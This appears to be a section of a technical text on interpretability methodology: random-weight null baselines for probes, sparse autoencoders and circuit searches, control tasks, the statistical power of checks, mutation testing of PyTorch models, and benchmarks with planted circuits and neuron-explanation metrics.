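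## Probes, features and circuits found in random networks

Random weights also provide a null check for probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit searches. Researchers use these methods to support claims, for example that a network represents sentiment or carries out a certain algorithm. A tester can run the same analysis on a network with random weights and see whether it supports the same claim, and for several methods it does. How much this counts against those methods depends partly on what random networks contain, which is more than one might expect.

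### Probing an untrained BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) includes a language-model counterpart to the salmon study. The researchers ran 300 sentences from the film site IMDb through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. At each layer, they computed the principal components of these averages (the directions in which the sentences differ most) and correlated each component with the sentences' sentiment. Several correlations were significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

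The correlations, like the salmon result, come from running many tests without correcting for their number. In both studies the researchers left out the correction on purpose, to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. Applying it should remove the correlations. The probe, by contrast, is accurate because a network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and the probe is trained on labels for those words. Suppose "good" has the vector (1, 2) and "bad" has (3, −1). A probe with the weights (−1/7, 4/7) returns 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Training can find such weights from the labels for almost any two vectors.

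The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the sample or the random seed, or nobody corrected for the number of tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about.

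The uncorrected correlations are an estimation error. Anyone who took the probe's accuracy as evidence that BERT computes sentiment would be making a mismatch.

### A p-value from random networks

To test a result, *The Dead Salmons* recommends applying the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and counting how many score at least as high as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

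Suppose a probe on the trained network gets 80% of its test sentences right, and the tester trains probes on 20 random networks. If none of those 20 probes reaches 80%, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just significant at the 0.05 level. If one does, $p$ is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is not significant. With only 18 random networks, $p$ could never fall below 1/19, or about 0.053, no matter how good the probe on the trained network was.

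The added 1 is for the trained network. If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to score highest, so the trained one would do so by chance 1 time in 21.

Even when the null networks are fully random, up to one random network in twenty would still pass at a threshold of 0.05, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon artifacts can remain is a little too strong. Testing several layers also raises the chance of a false positive, as testing many voxels did in the salmon study. For the 12 layers of BERT, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0042, and the tester would then need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass.

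The researchers tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each.

| Task | Trained model | What was random in the null | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | BERT | all weights | no layer significantly better than the null |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | all weights | only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | all weights except the embeddings | last layers better |

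On the sentiment task, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, so all of them would have counted as successes under the usual comparison. The later layers also did better than the random networks, but not significantly.

The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings (the initial vectors) and remains after a pass through random layers. The test measures what the trained network adds to it.

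In the place-name task, a probe on Pythia's trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through random layers, a probe on the last layer explained about 38%. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although the difference at the last layer was about 25 standard deviations. Without the random layers for comparison, a researcher might have credited the trained layers with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings.

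### Control tasks and shuffled labels

An older check randomizes the labels instead of the network. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a fixed, arbitrary label, so "bank" might have label 17 in every sentence. No network has learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which word goes with which label.

Researchers then compare the probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on the control, and a simpler probe scores 93% and 60%. The second result is better evidence about the network, because the simpler probe is much less able to learn a task by itself.

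Each word must keep the same label wherever it appears. If the labels were shuffled separately for every occurrence, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and a probe's accuracy on the real task would look impressive by comparison even if it had only memorized words.

Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, encountered this problem in networks that solve the equations of physics. Such a network takes a position and a time and returns, for example, the speed of a fluid. They tested whether its hidden layers represent quantities such as the steepness of a shock wave. The test compared each quantity with copies whose values had been shuffled across the grid of positions and times, and every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations.

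Shuffling makes the null too weak because it destroys smoothness. The real quantities vary smoothly in space and time, and so does almost anything a network computes from a position and a time, even with random weights, but the shuffled values are noise. Across the 4,000 grid points that Patil and colleagues held out for evaluation, an unrelated feature would typically have a correlation of about 0.016 with such noise. A correlation of 0.08 with the real quantity would therefore be five standard deviations above the null mean, though it explains less than 1% of the variance.

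The null networks were either untrained or trained on other equations. Those trained on other equations are a demanding null because they have learned to compute smooth, physically sensible functions other than the one being tested. For the Burgers equation, which describes shock waves, a probe explained 66% of the variance in the diffusion term, one of the quantities the network has to balance. In 95% of the null networks, it explained less than 8%. Five predictions about three new equations, made before any networks were trained on them, all held.

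### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three randomized versions:

- the models' actual weights before the first training step
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, in every weight matrix
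- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept

In a fourth version, they used the trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

To score the features, Heap and colleagues gave a large language model examples of text that activated a feature and had it write a description. They then gave the model more text with some tokens marked and had it judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The resulting auto-interpretability score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. They scored 100 features from each SAE.

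For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped at most layers, while the noise version scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the randomized versions scored worse than the trained ones. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random and trained models similarly well.

Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained models from the randomized ones. A feature that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomized models it stayed low because most features responded to only one token or a few. Such features are easy to describe, for example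 as "the word 'file'", and the descriptions are easy to check.

### Replies from SAE researchers

An early version of the study was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and readers compared it to the dead salmon. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the result, several people thought the problem was the scoring, not SAEs. One pointed out that all three random-network features shown in an appendix were single-token features. This person had found a feature in a trained model that tracked a token's position, and did not expect a random model to produce one like it.

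They also cited a check from Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs. On a one-layer model with random weights, Anthropic's researchers found many single-token features, for words such as "span" and "nature", but could not make sense of most of the others. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the tokens alone would give.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested the objection with other measures in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs. They trained SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B before and after the model's training.

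| Measure | Which model's SAEs did better |
|---|---|
| Predicting a concept from a few features | trained, clearly |
| Removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier | trained, clearly |
| Auto-interpretability | trained, slightly |
| Disrupting the probe for one concept without affecting others | random |

To test how well a correlation can be removed, researchers might train a classifier on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then switch off the gender-related features and measure how well the classifier tells professors from nurses when both groups include men and women.

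They advise against reading much into the random model's success on the last measure, because it depends on how far a probe's accuracy falls, and probes on the random model start lower. With all the activations available, probes reached 84% on the random model and 94% on the trained one. The warning is fair. They also give it for the measure of unwanted correlations, which depends on changes in a classifier's accuracy too, so the trained model's lead on that measure needs the same caution. The result for predicting concepts is better evidence, because the random model's SAEs did about as well as a few raw activation values, or worse.

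The replies are compatible with Heap and colleagues' conclusions. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average auto-interpretability score does not show that an SAE has found what a trained model has learned, not that SAEs miss it. Nobody in these replies defends the average score as sufficient evidence. A claim about an individual feature, such as the one that tracks position, needs evidence about that feature regardless of the average score.

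### What a random network contains

A null check requires a case with nothing to find. Random networks only partly meet this condition for SAEs, because the networks' activations retain structure from the input text.

Suppose a word's vector is already a sum of the kind SAEs look for, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, nearly all zero. A random layer without nonlinear steps multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, which gives

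$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but $z$ is the same. If the input was a sum of three directions, so is the output. An SAE that finds these three directions has correctly described the activations, even though training did not produce them.

Heap and colleagues also found that nonlinear random networks can make data sparser. They passed word vectors through a small two-layer random network, and SAEs could then rebuild the output with fewer active features than they needed for the input. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve existing structure or add to it.

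Random networks are probably a harder baseline to beat on text than on some other data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on chess transformers, in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, so sparse features of text tend to match concepts. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

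The residual stream is another source of similarity between trained and random networks. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, the collection of Jacobian lenses described earlier, compares how different checkpoints transform 32 fixed random directions. The results for a random model and the fully trained one had a cosine similarity of 0.509. This might suggest that half of what the lens measures was there before training, but the similarity comes from the residual stream, which carries each direction $v$ forward unchanged while the layers add to it:

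$$J^\top v = v + (J - I)^\top v$$

If the trained and random models each add a vector as long as $v$ to $v$, and the two added vectors are unrelated, the sums have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they share $v$. When the developer subtracted $v$ from both sides, the measured similarity fell from 0.509 to 0.008. The test on the random model therefore revealed a fault in the measure, which subtracting $v$ fixed.

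Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas trained only the embeddings of transformers and left the other weights random. The transformers still learned to carry out algorithms, so an explanation of how such a network solves its task could be correct even though most of its weights are random. Heap and colleagues' own networks differ because their embeddings were either random or trained together with layers that the researchers then replaced.

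### SAEs with random parts

A tester can also keep the trained model and randomize the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after first experimenting on artificial data with known features.

The artificial data works like a manufactured solution in engineering, because the correct answer, a list of 3,200 directions, is known in advance. The directions were drawn at random in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point is a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. Four kinds of SAE were then trained on the data, each set to the correct number of directions and the correct average number active at once.

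| Kind of SAE | Recovered when all directions were equally common | Recovered when some were much more common |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When the directions were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 (with cosine similarity above 0.8), yet it explained about 67% of the variance in the data. In the other setting, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% and found mainly the most common directions. An SAE could therefore reconstruct the data well without finding the right features.

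TopK keeps the same number of features active for every data point, which may have allowed fewer alternative solutions. Its advantage did not carry over to a real language model. The artificial directions also occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in text.

For the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

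- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or more.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide when a feature is active stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

The summary of results compares the fully trained SAE with the best restricted version on each measure. To interpret these scores, readers also need to know what a useless SAE would score.

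| Measure | Useless | Fully trained | Best restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 (frozen decoder) |
| Causal editing | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) |

Causal editing tests whether changing some features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others unchanged. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to no effect. At layer 19, all the SAEs, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their agreement there is little evidence of what they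 learned.

Korznikov and colleagues describe the restricted versions as matching the trained SAEs, but by their own statistics, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered several layers and models. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of concept prediction and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. The gaps were often small, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on these scores.

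The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Training can set $u$ freely, so the result can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature of the model, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but the constraint still leaves room for a good deal of learning.

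They also tested stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, where $u$ has a weight of only about 0.31, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, concept prediction from 0.66 to 0.64, and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68. This supports their view that concept prediction and causal editing depend little on learned directions. One reason may be the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will correlate by chance with a concept such as "this text is in French."

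They present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose the restricted versions as a baseline that new kinds of SAE should clearly beat.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits raise a problem that comparison with random networks can't solve. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

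Many circuits reproduced the network's output without error. The units of a given circuit could be read as logic gates in several ways, all consistent with the activations. The reverse approach was to start from two algorithms for XOR and look for each in the network. Both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

*The Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. The network still works if a tester sets either unit to zero, so $A$ alone and $B$ alone are each a perfect circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, since they are the same size.

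Interventions can show which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and the tester sets $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0, so that circuit is wrong. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

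A p-value from random networks would not have revealed the problem. The circuit with only $A$ reproduces the behaviour perfectly and might easily beat every random network, but the circuit with only $B$ might too.

Méloux and colleagues do not require an explanation to be unique. Either circuit may be enough if someone only wants to predict or control the network, but the claim that the network works through $A$ and not through $B$ needs more evidence.

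### Finding any algorithm in any network

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the network sees two pairs of shapes and must answer yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. One algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. The tester looks for a part of the network's hidden vector that stores the answer for the first pair, and replaces it with its value from another input. The network's output should then be the one the algorithm gives when its answer for the first pair is replaced in the same way. The share of replacements for which the two outputs agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

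The answer may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map that rewrites the hidden vector in new coordinates. They usually require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

An unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself, even if the network never compares the shapes. If the network has a different hidden vector for every input, the map can identify the input, work out whether the first pair of shapes matches, and write the answer into the first coordinate. When the tester changes that coordinate, the inverse map can return a hidden vector that makes the later layers give the required output.

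In experiments, Sutter and colleagues reached more than 80% accuracy on small networks with random weights. On language models with random weights, they reached 100% for indirect object identification, the name-completion task described earlier. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot solve the task.

With a powerful nonlinear map, causal abstraction could find an algorithm that the network does not implement. Defenders of the method can reply that few people use such maps, and Sutter and colleagues agree that linear maps avoid the problem. But using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. There is evidence that they sometimes do not, so this restriction could cause researchers to miss a real algorithm.

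In their experiments, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed. This suggests that measuring how complex the map has to be, and comparing that with the result for a random network, is more informative than checking whether an alignment exists. Control tasks similarly measure how much of a result the probe could have produced by itself.

### Choosing a null

Each null keeps some properties of the original and destroys others, so each answers a different question.

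| Null | What it keeps | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random weights | architecture and data | Does the result require training? |
| Shuffled weights, or random weights of matching scale | also the typical size of the weights | Does it require their learned arrangement? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | also what the embeddings learned | Do the layers add anything? |
| Early checkpoint | also what the model had learned by then | Did it arise later in training? |
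| Network trained on another task | general effects of training | Is it specific to this task? |
| Random dictionary | the trained model | Does it require learned SAE features? |
| Permuted labels | the trained model and its inputs | Could the probe fit arbitrary labels? |

The scale of the weights can greatly affect how closely a random network resembles a trained one. In Heap and colleagues' study, random networks whose weights matched the scale of the trained models' weights resembled those models more closely than the models' untrained versions did. A tester who used only the untrained versions might therefore have attributed some differences to training when they came from the scale of the weights.

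Not every null suits every method. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests rotating the activations at random. This is a useful null for a claim about individual units, because a rotation mixes them. It can't work for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same accuracy as before. If retraining such a probe on the rotated activations changes its accuracy, there is a bug in the code.

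In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two nulls, shuffled connections and the original model, lead to different conclusions. They recorded which SAE features in two layers of a language model tend to be active together. In the original model, the top 1% of features in the later layer received 42.7% of the total connection strength, far more than when the connections were shuffled. The concentration was about the same in a model further trained by reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only this model with shuffled connections would correctly conclude that the concentration was not due to chance, but might wrongly attribute it to reinforcement learning.

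They also tested whether fine-tuning on examples changed the pattern of connections. The fine-tuned models differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so more than half the apparent effect could have been variation between runs. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different seed is therefore a better null here than a random network.

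It also takes a lot of compute. The difference was 17.8 standard deviations larger than the average distance between runs, but with four repeated runs the p-value can't fall below 1/5, by the same reasoning as for the 20 random networks. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on the size of the effect and on a successful replication with a Llama model.

Chen and colleagues also found the fine-tuning effect when they replaced the SAE's learned directions with random ones. This strengthens their claim that fine-tuning had changed the model, because a change that appears with random directions can't be a product of the SAE's training. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, by contrast, good results from random directions weakened the case that SAEs had learned meaningful features.

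## What a pass and a failure prove

A check can fail because the check itself is faulty, though testers usually blame the code. A pass means little if faulty code would almost certainly have passed too, so it isn't always a reason to move on.

### From a failed check to a fault

Blaming the code or the method rests on three premises:

1. The method's definition, or the construction of the case, entails the required answer.
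2. The tester set up the case correctly.
3. The deviation is too large for numerical error.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library that runs 18 checks on neural networks written in PyTorch. These checks test models, not interpretability methods, but the reasoning is the same. Networks process inputs in batches to save time, so the output for one image should not depend on the others in its batch. One check replaces the first image with a copy of the second and requires the output for every image except the first to stay the same.

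| Model | What failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | batch check | wrong required answer |
| RWKV | running the model at all | faulty set-up |
| LowFormer | batch check | rounding |
| GCViT | batch check | bug in the model's code |

CLIP matches pictures with captions by comparing every picture in the batch with every caption, so its outputs are supposed to depend on the rest of the batch. RWKV failed because Gwardys had tested a reduced version, and the reduction had broken the model. With LowFormer, the graphics card used a low-precision number format, and the rounding for one image depended on the other images in the batch. The outputs changed by about 0.00017 of their scale, and the difference disappeared in a more precise format.

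Only GCViT had a real bug. It cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. With two images of two windows each, the windows come from images 1, 1, 2, 2, but the code supplied the summaries in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, so some windows got the summary of another image. The model's scores, which averaged 0.21 in size, changed by up to 0.01 depending on what else was in the batch. Replacing one function call reduced this change to 0.0000003.

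It makes sense to start looking for the false premise by repeating the check in higher precision, since that takes the least effort. The next step is to undo whatever the tester changed to create the case, such as a reduction in model size. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the random-weights test also concerns the set-up, because in a picture with only one object there may be nothing else for even a good map to mark.

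If the check still fails, the tester should derive the required answer again, preferably by hand on a tiny example. This could catch the mistake of expecting the identity matrix from Jacobian-lens code that averages over all pairs of positions. The tester can also use the example to tell a bug from a bad method. If the code returns what the method's definition gives, the code is right and any remaining objection is to the definition. The code and the method can both be at fault, as with Guided BackProp, whose maps still ignored the last layer after researchers fixed a bug in the test code.

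### How much a pass is worth

A pass is worth as much as the check's power, the probability that it fails when there is a bug. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 programs have a bug and that the check never fails a sound program. If it catches 25% of bugs, 225 faulty programs pass along with the 700 sound ones, so a program that has passed still has a 24% chance of a bug. If it catches 90%, only 30 faulty programs pass, and the chance is 4%. In general,

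$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{bug})\,(1 - \text{power})}{P(\text{bug})\,(1 - \text{power}) + 1 - P(\text{bug})}$$

False alarms matter more for interpreting a failure than a pass. Suppose the check catches 78% of bugs and wrongly fails 5% of sound programs. Among the same 1,000 programs, 300 of which have a bug, it fails 234 faulty programs and 35 sound ones, so 87% of failures indicate a real bug. In a mature library where only 20 programs in 1,000 have a bug, it fails about 16 faulty programs and 49 sound ones, so only about a quarter of failures do. A failure there is still worth investigating, since GCViT came from a widely used library.

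Passing several checks helps only if they catch different bugs. If the patching code has a 30% prior chance of containing a bug, and that bug is equally likely to be any one of the five faults listed in the earlier section on patching, the checks from that section give the following results.

| Checks passed | Faults they would catch | Remaining chance of a bug |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 5 | 30% |
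| self-patch | 2 of 5 | 20% |
| full patch | 4 of 5 | 8% |
| self-patch and full patch | 4 of 5 | 8% |
| full patch and first-position patch | 5 of 5 | 0% |

The full patch already catches both faults that the self-patch can catch, so running the self-patch as well adds nothing. Repeating the self-patch at all 48 layers would also add little, because a hook that never runs would pass at every one. The 0% in the last row applies only to the listed faults.

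A check that holds by construction has zero power, so the chance of a bug is 30% before and after it. Equal shares pass the sum check this way. Gwardys avoided a similar problem when choosing a single number that every weight in a network should affect. The outputs of a softmax always add up to 1, so their sum stays the same even if a change of weights moves them from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4). Multiplying the outputs by 2 and 5 before adding them gives 2.9 before the change and 3.2 after it. The library uses random multipliers for this reason.

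A test's power also depends on the kind of fault. A comparison with random networks cannot detect the earlier problem, where two circuits both reproduce a behaviour perfectly. *The Dead Salmons* accordingly calls ruling out random-network artifacts "a low bar".

### Planted bugs

Mutation testing directly estimates the power of a set of checks. The tester introduces one small mistake into working code, such as changing "<" to ">", and runs the checks. Each altered version is called a mutant, and the share of mutants that fail the checks is the estimate.

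Some mutants don't help measure a test's power and have to be excluded. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) started with 403 mutants of a forecasting program and removed those that crashed and those that changed only printed messages or training settings, which left 44 real bugs. Its checks, which required the output to respond in a certain way to changes in the input, caught 29 of them, or 66%.

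Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 models and used the results to improve the library. Those models could no longer provide a fair test, so Gwardys froze the code and tested it on 191 models from other families. An alarm counted only if the unmodified model had not already failed.

| Tool | Planted bugs caught | Unmodified models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 11 of 191 |
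| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% | 24 of 191 |
| Checks of an older library | 40% | 45 of 191 |
| Training repeatedly on one batch | 22% | 0 of 191 |
| Running one training step | 0% | 0 of 191 |

The older checks raised an alarm on 64% of the mutants, but many of these alarms had nothing to do with the planted bug, so counting every alarm as a detection would overstate how many planted bugs the checks caught. As a control, Gwardys planted a change with no effect on the model, and torchtest2 raised no new alarm on any of the 190 models that received it.

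The 78% average combines very different rates for different mistakes. On the first 103 models, the library failed every model that wrongly used statistics of the current batch at test time, but only 3% of those that left dropout (random switching-off of units) active. It usually gives a warning for active dropout instead, because some developers leave it on deliberately. The average is therefore a poor guide for a tester who mostly makes the dropout mistake.

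A looser tolerance reduces false alarms but misses more bugs. In DistilBERT, a planted bug that mixed the inputs of a batch changed the scores by only 0.0000025, which was below the tolerance, so the check missed it. Gwardys added a warning for smaller changes. Later, to remove the false alarm on LowFormer, the library began to repeat suspicious comparisons in higher precision. This also changed the results for three planted bugs from failures to warnings or passes, because their effects were about as small as the rounding error.

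Whether a test catches a bug also depends on the model. On 29 architectures, torchtest2 flagged 86% of mutants when the weights were trained and 79% when they were random. Gwardys suspects the difference arises because a trained model's outputs vary more with its input, but did not test this. The double-normalization bug in lens code is a clear example of a bug that a test can miss on an untrained model, since it is invisible while all gains are still 1.

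Planted bugs may not resemble the ones people make. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Nine were silent bugs, and the library could detect only three of them, because the others lay in code around the model. One program, for example, shuffled inputs and labels separately. The library flagged all three bugs it could detect. If it catches only three in nine bugs, the chance of a bug after a pass would be 22%, compared with 9% if it catches 78%. Nine bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but a second collection gave a similar result, with three of 18 errors detectable by the library.

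A pass also covers only the inputs the tester ran. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) examined AI systems that translate C programs into Rust and check their own work. Of the 160 defects it found, 121 appeared only on inputs that the systems' checks had not run.

The same procedure would work for interpretability code. The four silent lens mistakes described earlier are ready-made mutants.

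### Planted mechanisms

Planted bugs test whether a check detects faulty code. To test whether a correctly coded method finds what is in a network, researchers plant a mechanism in the network instead.

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which components do what. But most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and it never stores several features in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to imitate compiled ones. In both models, they replaced the same component's activation on one input with its activation on another, and penalized the new model if its output then differed from the compiled model's.

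This alone was not enough, because components outside the circuit could still affect the output. For example, two heads outside the circuit could add 5 and −5 to a score, leaving the output correct until someone patched one of them. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalized any change in the output. The benchmark has 86 models, 85 of them based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

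Five search methods were tested on 16 of the models. ACDC, which patches connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had found no clear difference between them. Attribution patching of connections did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC.

The main objection to planted mechanisms is that they may be unlike learned ones, and the result for plain attribution patching illustrates this. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right output. A method that relies on gradients could fail there and still work on an ordinary network. This also weakens their argument that a method which fails on such small models will not work on large ones, because the argument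 assumes that planted models are easier in every respect.

There is some evidence that these models are realistic. The weights in one plotted layer were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. When the components that ACDC rejected were removed, these models' accuracy also followed that of ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. However, each model has a single small task, and components outside the planted circuits also had effects under zero ablation, so the answer key depends on the type of ablation even here.

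One could instead study learned mechanisms that are simple enough to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with nearly all weights at zero. Some of their neurons track simple things, such as how deeply a list is nested. Nobody planted these circuits, which answers the objection, but researchers had to find them by pruning and inspection, so a mistake in that process would end up in the answer key. Forcing more weights to zero also makes a model of the same size less capable.

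Planted models need checking too. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench but could use only eight. For 21 of the others, the trained transformer did not reproduce its program on new inputs, and the remaining one took too long to compile. Without the check on new inputs, a method could have been marked as failing because it didn't find a mechanism that wasn't there.

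Newer work uses planted circuits to test things other than search methods. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. An AI agent is given a circuit and must work out what each component does, and the correct answers come from the source program. Because the circuits are unfamiliar, the agent is also less likely to be repeating something from published papers.

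Geng and colleagues used InterpBench to test the faithfulness score by comparing each planted circuit with edited versions of the same size. In 72% of comparisons on one task under zero ablation, the score was higher for the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well, and that circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. On another task, the score never misranked a pair that included the planted circuit, but under zero ablation it misranked 18% of the pairs of edited circuits. A score can therefore rank the correct circuit above its edited versions and still be a poor guide for a search that has not yet found that circuit.

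Planted answers can also test methods for finding features, as Korznikov and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders using artificial data. If a method fails to recover the planted answer, it does not work on all models of that kind. A pass is evidence that the method works, but only on models that resemble the planted one in the ways that matter to the method.

### Checking the metrics

A metric that scores explanations can be faulty too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 metrics for descriptions of neurons, such as "responds to pets". Each metric compares the inputs that activate the neuron with those that fit the description.

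The missing labels and extra labels tests both damage a correct description. The missing labels test deletes about half of the labels at random, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are about twice as many, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every version of both tests.

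Suppose that 6 of 10,000 pictures activate a neuron and that these are exactly the pictures of pets. Oikarinen and colleagues define recall as the share of activating pictures that fit the neuron's description. Precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Accuracy is the share of all pictures on which the description and the neuron agree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

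| Labels | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half missing (3) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.5 |
| Six extra (12) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9994 | 0.5 |

Only IoU falls noticeably in both tests. Accuracy barely changes because nearly all pictures neither contain a pet nor activate the neuron. Five metrics passed (IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve), two were borderline, and eleven failed. The failures include recall, which researchers measure when they show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most.

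Correlation fails if researchers calculate it on the strongest activations plus a few random inputs, as some well-known studies of language models did. In the example, 25 random pictures have only about a 1.5% chance of including one of the six wrong labels, so the score usually can't reflect them.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests even though it depends on a neuron's average activation. If the activations and labels are both (1, 0, 0, 0), the cosine is 1. Adding 1 to every activation gives (2, 1, 1, 1) and lowers the cosine to 0.76, although the description fits as well as before and the correlation is still 1.

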